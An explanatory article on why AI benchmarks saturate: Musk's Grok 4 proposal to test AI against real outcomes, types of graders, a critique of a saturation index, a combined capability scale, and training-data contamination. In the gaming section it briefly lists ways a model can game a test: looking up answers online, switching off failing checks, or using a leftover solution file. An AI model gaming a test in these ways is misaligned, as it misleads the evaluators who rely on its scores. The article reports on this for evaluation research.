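# Saturated AI benchmarks and the use of real-world outcomes to judge AI capability

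## Benchmarks and the proposal to judge AI by real results

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers announce new models with benchmark scores, and policy analysts cite the scores as evidence of progress. Many of the best-known benchmarks have become too easy for frontier models, the most capable at a given date. Some researchers and company leaders therefore want to judge AI by what happens when people put its work to use.

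Elon Musk argued for judging AI by real-world results on July 9, 2025, at the livestreamed launch of Grok 4, a language model from his company xAI. "We actually are running out of actual test questions to ask," Musk said, according to the transcript in Elon Musk Thinking's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a podcast repost of the event. He said that even written questions humans could hardly answer were becoming trivial for AI. Analytics India Magazine's *Musk’s Grok-4 Crushes Benchmarks, Beats OpenAI & Google in RL* quotes his alternative, "The ultimate reasoning test is reality." If an AI designs a rocket, a car or a medicine, Musk said, the test is whether the rocket reaches orbit, the car drives or the medicine works. His reason was that physics is a law and everything else is a recommendation, a remark Buntz (2025) also reported in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts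 across all fields*.

The remark was partly about training. Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, a co-founder of xAI, had just described a bottleneck in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives feedback on whether its answers are right. As the model improved, xAI had fewer problems left that were both hard for the model and possible to check reliably. Musk proposed closing the reinforcement learning loop "around reality", using real results to train the models as well as test them.

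The same event also included many ordinary benchmark scores. The table combines figures from xAI's announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), with Humanity's Last Exam results from Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* and two science and mathematics results from Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records*. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their results.

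| Benchmark | Content | Announced result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, full set | 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 disciplines | 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools, 44.4% for Heavy |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | The same exam without its image questions | 50.7% for Heavy |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 87.5%, and 88.9% for Heavy |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% for Heavy |
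| USAMO 2025 | Olympiad proofs | 61.9% for Heavy |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 15.9%, against about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4 |
| Vending-Bench | A simulated vending machine business | $4,694 net worth, against $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for humans |

The Humanity's Last Exam figures came from xAI's internal testing. Scientific American reported that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation confirmed the ARC-AGI-2 result by running its own test on data xAI had not seen. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench and ran that test itself. xAI wrote that Grok 4 Heavy "saturates most academic benchmarks". A perfect AIME score fits that description, but Heavy still got more than half the questions wrong on the full Humanity's Last Exam.

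### From one question to a score

A benchmark consists of tasks, a test setup, a grader and a score. Each task combines a question with a rule for what counts as success. For example, a question might read: *A tank holds 600 litres of water. A pump removes 25 litres a minute while a tap adds 5. After how many minutes is the tank empty?* The answer is 30, because the tank loses a net 20 litres a minute.

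Before testing any model, the evaluator decides what instructions to include with the question ("end with a single number on the last line"), which tools the model may use, such as a calculator or a web search, and how much reasoning it may do before answering. Software then sends the question to the model and records all of its output.

Suppose the model works through the subtraction and ends with "30". The grader, which decides whether that is correct, can be a few lines of code that compare the last line with the stored answer. If the code requires an exact match, a model that ends with "half an hour" gets no credit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this brittleness as a known weakness of graders written in code. It also gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the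 grader looked in only one place, a model could write a correct script and still fail.

Models give different answers on different runs, so evaluators often ask each question several times and call each attempt a trial. If a model gets the tank question right in four of five trials, it scores 80% on that question. The benchmark score is usually the average over all the questions, so in a benchmark of 200 questions, the tank question can change the score by at most half a percentage point.

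Evaluators can combine the trials in other ways, which give very different numbers. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The first measure is called pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of trials. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough, and pass^k where users need reliable behavior every time.

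A benchmark score depends on the setup as well as the model. On the full Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised Grok 4's score from 25.4% to 38.6% on the same questions, and several copies working together reached 44.4%. The 50.7% in xAI's announcement also required leaving out the questions with images. All four results are legitimate. The setup matters especially for agents, AI models that act over many steps with tools instead of giving one answer, because the surrounding software handles part of the task.

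### Why the field came to rely on benchmarks

Benchmarks began partly as a tool for deciding what to fund, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and grew into machine learning's main method for evaluating models. In 1987 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran its first benchmark on turning speech into text, and the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. That result helped bring on a long period in which AI attracted little interest or funding, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts.

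ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs used to test how well programs can name what each one shows. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers made far fewer mistakes than the other algorithms, and the result set off the "deep learning revolution", the turn of the whole field towards neural networks with many layers. The result was convincing even without a theory of why such networks ought to work, because the competing programs had sorted the same photographs under the same rule.

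The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes how benchmarks work in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers split the data in two, let developers do anything they like with the training part, and rank the resulting models on the test part. ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade, even though researchers put the test part on the internet and reused it for years. Under statistical theory, the test part should have been kept locked away, and reusing it so freely should have ruined the benchmark.

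Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections too, although their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to match ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, but adds that they are less stable for today's language models, whose developers train them on much of the internet and test them on many tasks at once.

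Benchmarks also give a scattered field a common target. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for other kinds of test, but they still consider losing that common target a real drawback of moving away from benchmarks.

### Graders by distance from the world

Musk's proposal would keep the same tasks but change the grader. Graders differ in how much their verdicts depend on real-world results. In rough order from least to most, they are an answer key, a program that checks the output, a human judge, a paying customer, and a physical measurement.

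An answer key lets people grade work they could not do themselves, as long as somebody else has already done it. Whoever wrote the tank question worked out the answer, 30, in advance, and the grader checks only whether the response matches it. At the Grok 4 launch, an xAI employee gave the model a mathematics problem from Humanity's Last Exam, admitted to not really understanding the mathematics, and said the result was correct, having looked up the answer beforehand.

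**Program.** A program can grade work without a prepared answer if there is a test that any good answer will pass. For the tank, the model might write the software that controls the pump, and the evaluator would run it on a simulated tank. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, works this way. Models receive reported faults from real software projects, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. Programs can even grade solutions to problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a set of open mathematics problems chosen because a computer can check a proposed solution.

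Vending-Bench also belongs with the benchmarks, though its results are in dollars. The model orders stock, deals with suppliers and sets prices, but the business and its $4,694 are simulated.

A **human judge** can grade the model's work. An engineer, for example, might read and mark its plan for draining the tank. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and Epoch AI recommends making more use of the practices by which people already judge each other's work. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another AI model as the grader. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of long work tasks, was designed for expert graders, but Kapoor and colleagues note that its results commonly come from a version with an AI grader. An AI grader is best placed just short of the human judge, since it stands in for one. *Automated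 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

One way to judge AI by real results is to see whether customers pay for its work. A farmer who buys an AI's drainage plan and later comes back for another has judged the first one worth paying for. Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a test of this kind by having the model Claude manage a small office shop with real customers and stock. Customers don't need a rubric, but they also don't have to explain their choices, so a sale doesn't show exactly what they liked.

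**Physical measurement.** Somebody switches on the pump and times it. If the filter is half clogged, the tank might take 37 minutes to empty, and the prediction about this tank would be wrong even though the sum was right. Musk's rocket, car and medicine all belong at this end of the scale. The line between physical measurement and simulation is less sharp than it looks. Earlier at the same launch, Musk said Tesla's crash simulations are now so accurate that when a physical test disagrees with one, engineers assume something is wrong with the car they tested.

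This order ranks graders only by distance, not by cost or accuracy, and one evaluation can use several graders. It differs from the five-level gradient in Kapoor and colleagues, which runs from question-and-answer tests through open-ended chat and agent benchmarks to long tasks in real settings. That gradient sorts whole evaluations by features such as their length and whether people may step in to help, and a long real-world task can still be graded by an expert who reads the records.

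### Saturation, proxies, gaming and outcomes

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score near its ceiling and it no longer reliably separates them. On MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes the benchmark as essentially "solved". A saturated benchmark can still be useful for weaker models, or for checking that a new version has not lost an old skill. Prominent benchmarks now often saturate within a year or two.

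A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure. The tank score is a proxy for competence with practical arithmetic, and sales in the office shop are a proxy for competence at running a business. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading adds its own bias, because it encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score.

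*Gaming* means raising the score without having the ability, or producing the result, that the score is meant to show. A developer can do it by training a model on the test questions. The same guidance lists some ways a model can do it during the test: searching online for the answers, switching off the checks that its code fails, or finding a solution file left in the test environment.

A low score can also mislead. Anthropic describes a simulated flight booking in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the task as written, though its solution was better for the customer.

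*Outcome-based evaluation* means judging an AI by a measured result in the world instead of by agreement with a prepared answer. On the scale of graders, it covers paying customers and physical measurements. The term can be confusing because evaluators already use "outcome" more narrowly. Anthropic defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the test environment. For example, when an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Kapoor and colleagues likewise use "outcome-only" for agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, that record whether the agent completed a task but not how. In both cases, a program checks the result inside an environment that the evaluator built. Musk's version of the flight test would check whether a passenger had a seat on a real plane.

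## How saturation is defined and measured

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported the 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported the 74.2%, which Claude Fable 5.2 scored with tools.

FrontierMath scores rose even faster. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems for the research group Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. When Tier 4, the hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later the best score was 97.6%, as reported in OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

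The table adds some intermediate scores. The GPT-5 Pro score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro score is from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The scores for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are from OpenAI's announcement.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Best model in the original paper | 8% | No tools |
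| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 | 25.4% | No tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 | 38.6% | Tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | Tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | Tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Tools |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Version 1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Version 1 |
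| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Version 1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Version 2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Version 2 |

Neither series is a clean comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, the early model had no tools and the latest one did. Tools raised Grok 4's score by 13 points, so they can explain some of the 66-point rise, but probably not most of it.

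Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such errors can cause correct work to be marked wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one case from January 2026 in which Epoch AI found a grader error, regraded the old answers and adjusted the scores. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may therefore come from repairs to the benchmark.

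The tier is also small. Two of its remaining 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI scores models on the other 41. Each problem is therefore worth 2.4 points, and a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. Chance matters with so few problems. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the first version, once through the ordinary web app and once with its own test software. The model solved six of the 48 problems in each run, and eight different problems in total.

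### Saturation and stagnation

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of weaknesses in AI testing, defines saturation as a benchmark's reduced ability to tell the models of interest apart. This often happens near the top of the scale but can happen lower down. The review rejects a fixed score threshold, such as 95% for the best model, as a general criterion.

Human performance is another possible threshold. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does not use it because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently, and because a benchmark can still separate models long after they have all surpassed people.

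Akhtar and colleagues follow the usual definition in calling a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling, which they infer from the scores themselves. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*. This can happen because all current models share a weakness, or because the test is noisy or faulty. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again when a new kind of model arrives.

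ARC-AGI-1 is an older set of the same kind of abstract reasoning puzzles as ARC-AGI-2. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) use it as their example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough in model design. Top scores have since come close to the maximum, and OpenAI lists five models that score between 97.5% and 98.5%.

Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of a benchmark's noise and true ceiling rarely exist. If a test's answer key contains errors, its ceiling is below 100%, and finding out how far below requires checking the key.

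### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. They chose the fifth-best model because most of the benchmarks they studied had scores for about five to seven recent, highly capable models.

The calculation begins with the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For a model that answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the usual formula is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller "effective" size, *m* = √n. For the difference between the top score, s₁, and the fifth score, s₅, they combine the two errors:

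SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Dividing the gap by this error gives R, the normalised gap, and a last step turns R into an index S between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the top and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues divide S into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

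For example, a benchmark might have 400 questions, with the best model scoring 92% and the fifth-best 89%. The effective size is √400, or 20. The two variance terms are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979, which add up to 0.1715. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.093, or 9.3 percentage points. The gap between the two scores is 3 points, so R is 0.32 and S is about 0.90, which puts the benchmark in the very high bin.

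If the calculation uses all 400 questions instead, the standard error shrinks to 2.1 points, R rises to 1.45 and S drops to about 0.12, which is in the low bin. For the same models and answers, choosing √n over n moves the benchmark from one end of the scale nearly to the other.

The same thing happens with real scores. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues calculated an S of 0.92. Using all 500 problems in the calculation would give about 0.14.

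The stated reason for using the square root of *n* is practical. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and very low index values almost regardless of their content. There is also a statistical case for some reduction, though not for the square root in particular. The usual formula accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that prompt wording, contamination and small differences in procedure can matter as much as the gap between two top models, and adding questions doesn't remove those effects.

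When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √n to n, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same bin. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but much weaker for counting how many are saturated.

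### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

The researchers collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from highly cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size, who wrote it and whether its questions were public.

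Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts use the square-root setting and scores that are now about a year old, so they exclude models released since then.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share in the top two bins was 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five. An age effect is plausible, but this comparison alone is weak evidence for it. In a joint analysis of all the properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors, and Akhtar and colleagues rely on that analysis when they describe saturation as mainly a product of long exposure and limited measurement precision. Perhaps more striking is that over 40% of the benchmarks under two years old were already saturated by this measure.

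Several common precautions made no detectable difference to saturation, including keeping questions private so that models can't train on them. The private benchmarks in the study looked about as saturated as the public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence. But their sample had only four private benchmarks. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so we would expect about two of the four to be saturated if secrecy had no effect, and about one if it halved the risk. Four cases are too few to tell these two possibilities apart reliably, so I would not read the result as evidence that private questions don't help.

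The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 benchmarks that offer fixed options, such as multiple choice, and 31 that ask for free-form answers. The two groups were of similar age. Benchmarks with free-form answers did not seem to stay useful for longer.

Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which could explain the difference. Widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, but that link was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

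Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues present expert writing as a source of resilience in their abstract, but note in the body of the paper that age still complicates the comparison. One of their two examples of a resilient expert-made benchmark was ARC-AGI, and scores of 97.5% and above on its first version suggest that its resilience was temporary.

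### Test size, shared questions and the ceiling

Test size was among the strongest predictors of low saturation, and the researchers recommend larger tests partly for that reason. But the index is calculated partly from test size, so if two benchmarks have identical top scores, the one with more questions automatically gets a lower S. On a benchmark of 1,600 questions, scores of 92% and 89% would give an S of about 0.81 instead of 0.90, with no change in the models' performance. Because some of the correlation comes from how S is defined, it isn't independent support for larger tests. The recommendation is still sound, since more questions allow finer distinctions.

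The bins are also hard to reconcile with ordinary statistical practice. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically similar when their scores differ by no more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% standard. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an S of about 0.02, so nearly every benchmark in the *low* saturation bin would fail to separate the first model from the fifth by the study's own test. For example, the study presents Humanity's Last Exam as a benchmark with strong power to separate models, but its R is only 1.23, which gives an S of 0.22.

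In that case, the description is right and the shrunken sample size causes the problem. The exam has 2,500 questions, and the scores of its top five models spanned 11.4 points, far more than chance would explain under the ordinary formula. The distortion grows with the number of questions. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, using the square root as the sample size makes the standard error ten times larger than usual, so the benchmark could count as highly saturated even if its first and fifth models were almost six ordinary standard errors apart.

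Switching to the full sample size would not by itself fix the index, however. Five equally able models will rarely get the same score. If their errors are independent, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 1.6 standard errors of the difference. A gap of that size gives an S of 0.07, so a benchmark could fall in the low bin even if its leading models' scores differ only by luck.

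Another problem is that leaderboards show only totals, even though both models answered the same questions. In the 400-question example, the higher-scoring model got 368 right and the other got 356. Suppose the higher-scoring model solved everything the other did, plus 12 more. If the two were equally capable, each of those 12 questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of all 12 favoring the same one would be about 1 in 2,000. Now suppose they disagreed on 52 questions, which split 32 to 20. A split at least that uneven would happen by luck about one time in eight. The totals and S are the same in both cases. Question-by-question results would let readers distinguish strong evidence from weak, which is a good reason for developers to publish them.

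The index also leaves out half of the definition, the requirement that scores be near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 30%. LiveBench gets an S of 0.99 in the study, higher than MATH-500, although its top models score only about 79%. The researchers attribute this to stagnation, but they still label the bin "very high saturation".

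If anything, the formula gets the direction wrong, because the same gap between models makes a test look more saturated when they score around 50% than when they score near the top. This happens because the chance variation in a score is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards either end of the scale. A one-point gap on a 500-question test gives an S above 0.99 when the models score around 50%, compared with 0.92 for MATH-500, where scores are near the top.

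FrontierMath Tier 4 shows the opposite mismatch. OpenAI lists five models on its second version, with scores of 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. Putting the first and last of these into the formula, with 41 questions, gives an S of about 0.18, or low saturation. Yet both OpenAI and Epoch AI call the tier saturated, meaning that it has no room left to measure a better model, since GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem. The index measures whether the benchmark separates existing models, and Tier 4 separated those quite well. That is useful to a customer choosing among current models, but a developer choosing a test for its next model needs to know how much room is left.

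These objections apply to the measurement and don't change the basic finding that the top models have similar scores on many widely used benchmarks. The details of the index matter beyond the original study because *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has already extended it to seven writing benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues caution that scores from human or AI judges need a separate noise estimate, because the formula was made for tests that average right and wrong answers.

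### When saturation means mastery

A saturated benchmark can be good news. If the benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it claims to measure, top scores for every leading model may mean that the models have mastered the task, such as reading handwritten digits. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and call saturation a neutral phenomenon.

Scores can also bunch together because the test is too small to show real differences, because it covers only the easy part of a skill, or because an average hides a weakness in one kind of question. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a benchmark with known faults as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about AI's abilities is settled. They worry especially about governments that write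 fixed lists of benchmarks into their procedures and can't revise those lists as fast as the benchmarks saturate.

Whether a task looks mastered can depend on how it is scored. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On single attempts, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. When models got credit only for succeeding consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The models have therefore not mastered the task for someone who needs the right answer every time, and the benchmark can still measure differences between them.

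Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to publish the uncertainty in their scores, refresh the questions and decide in advance when to retire a test. Some testers already retire old tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers.

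### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Replacing saturated benchmarks makes it harder to compare models over time. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, because the old tests are too easy for the new model and the new tests are too hard for the old one. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to address this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, *a*, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

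score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve is flat near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it.

A benchmark separates models well only on the steep middle part of its curve. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.28 for OpenAI's o1 and 2.51 for its successor o3, on a scale they fixed by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On WinoGrande, the formula predicts 90.7% for o1 and 92.5% for o3, a gap of less than two points. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.4, it predicts 47.0% and 52.7%, a gap about three times as large.

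Ho and colleagues took 1,324 existing scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and computed the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models link them. For example, a middling model might share an easy test with an old model and a harder test with a new one. The researchers left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because these overlapped too little with the rest.

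A saturated benchmark is still useful in this scheme. It now helps little in measuring the newest models, but its older scores still fix the positions of weaker ones, which serve as reference points for the scale. Combining the benchmarks let Ho and colleagues follow the best models over several years. They found an average gain of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The capability estimates also correlate with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete.

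This method assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but defend it as the simplest thing to try first. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, on a rescaled version of the original units. Fable 5.1 led the software version by 167 to 164, so which model ranks as more capable depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

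Joining benchmarks can't reliably rank two models that score close to 100% on every test they share, because the curve is flat for both and their order is mostly noise. The curve also never quite reaches 100%, so perfect scores alone would push a model's estimated capability up without limit. Ho and colleagues add a penalty on extreme values, which keeps the estimate finite but can't show how good the model really is.

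The scale therefore always needs new tests that are hard for the best models but not impossible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) introduced one candidate for the top end, a set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but scores so near zero lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues found that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have yet done well enough on them to show where the steep part begins.

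Errors and gaming also affect the combined scale. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general. If they do that on several benchmarks in the collection, the model's estimated capability rises, and no one can tell from the scores whether the improvement is real.

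## Why written questions become easy so quickly

A benchmark score can rise because models improved, developers trained on similar questions, answers leaked, or the software around the model got better. Usually several of these happen at once, and flawed questions distort scores further. The cause matters to anyone relying on the score, since leaked answers raise it without showing any ability, while better software may help a customer as much as it helps the score.

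### Training on checkable answers

If a program can check the answer to a question, a developer can use that question to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning on automatically graded answers, the model attempts the same question many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the key. The training software then adjusts the model to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely and that in failed attempts less likely.

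In one common version, the credit for each attempt is its score minus the group's average score. Suppose the model gets the tank question right in two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so the two correct attempts get +0.75 each and the six wrong ones get −0.25 each. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens in about 10% of groups for a question the model solves 25% of the time, and in 92% of groups for one it solves 1% of the time. Developers therefore need hard questions that the model can sometimes solve, and they need new ones as it improves. At the Grok 4 launch, Wu described a shortage of such questions.

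This kind of training suits self-contained questions with a short, definite answer that software can grade in seconds. Benchmark questions have the same properties because they also need to be easy to grade. So even if a developer never looks at a benchmark, the training concentrates on similar work. The model gets less direct practice at tasks with no answer key, such as deciding what a client really wants.

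Some habits a model learns this way are useful everywhere, such as checking a calculation before relying on it. Others may help only in tests, such as expecting every problem to have a neat solution. Developers rarely publish their training questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of an improvement in test scores will carry over to other work.

### Practice tasks modelled on a benchmark

Developers can also train a model for a specific benchmark, even if its questions are secret, by writing similar tasks or buying them from specialist companies. The ARC tests come with public practice tasks. OpenAI trained its o3 model on them, and o3 then scored 75.7% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

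The yearly ARC Prize contests give some idea of how much practice alone can raise scores, because many entrants use small models. ARC Prize (2025) reported a winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 15.9% for Grok 4 that July. The winning team, from NVIDIA, generated its own practice puzzles for a model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% in the 2026 contest.

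A model that small has little room for general knowledge and can presumably do little besides these puzzles. François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure general reasoning, so the result is strong evidence that practice on a format can raise a score without producing the broader ability a test is meant to measure.

### Leaked questions and answers

Contamination means that a model's training data contain the test questions or answers, or close variants of them. This can happen by accident. For example, the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public software projects. The original repairs and release notes are on the open internet, where AI developers collect training data.

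OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company came to suspect a problem after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model could pass one of them, a change to the web framework Django, only by adding a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly placed it around Django 4.1.

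To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it question three other models over 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. Another model rated how much task-specific information they revealed. For the worst cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested recalled details like these for at least some tasks.

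Such recall is good evidence that a model saw the task in training, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. A model may recite a repair it could have worked out anyway, or benefit from one it can't recite. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, contamination on those tasks added about six points to its score. The true figure could be lower if some were lucky guesses, or higher if memory also helped on ordinary tasks.

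Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks gives another estimate of how much memorised answers raise scores. In 2024, ARC Prize tested five models on both kinds of ARC-AGI-1 task, and all five did worse on the hidden ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14%, GPT-4o from 9% to 5%, and o1-preview from 21.2% to 18%. But there were only 100 hidden tasks, so the standard error of Claude's seven-point gap is about four points. The hidden tasks may also have been harder. A clean comparison would draw the public and hidden tasks at random from one pool. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on hidden tasks, which keeps memorised answers out of its headline results.

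### More computation and a better test setup

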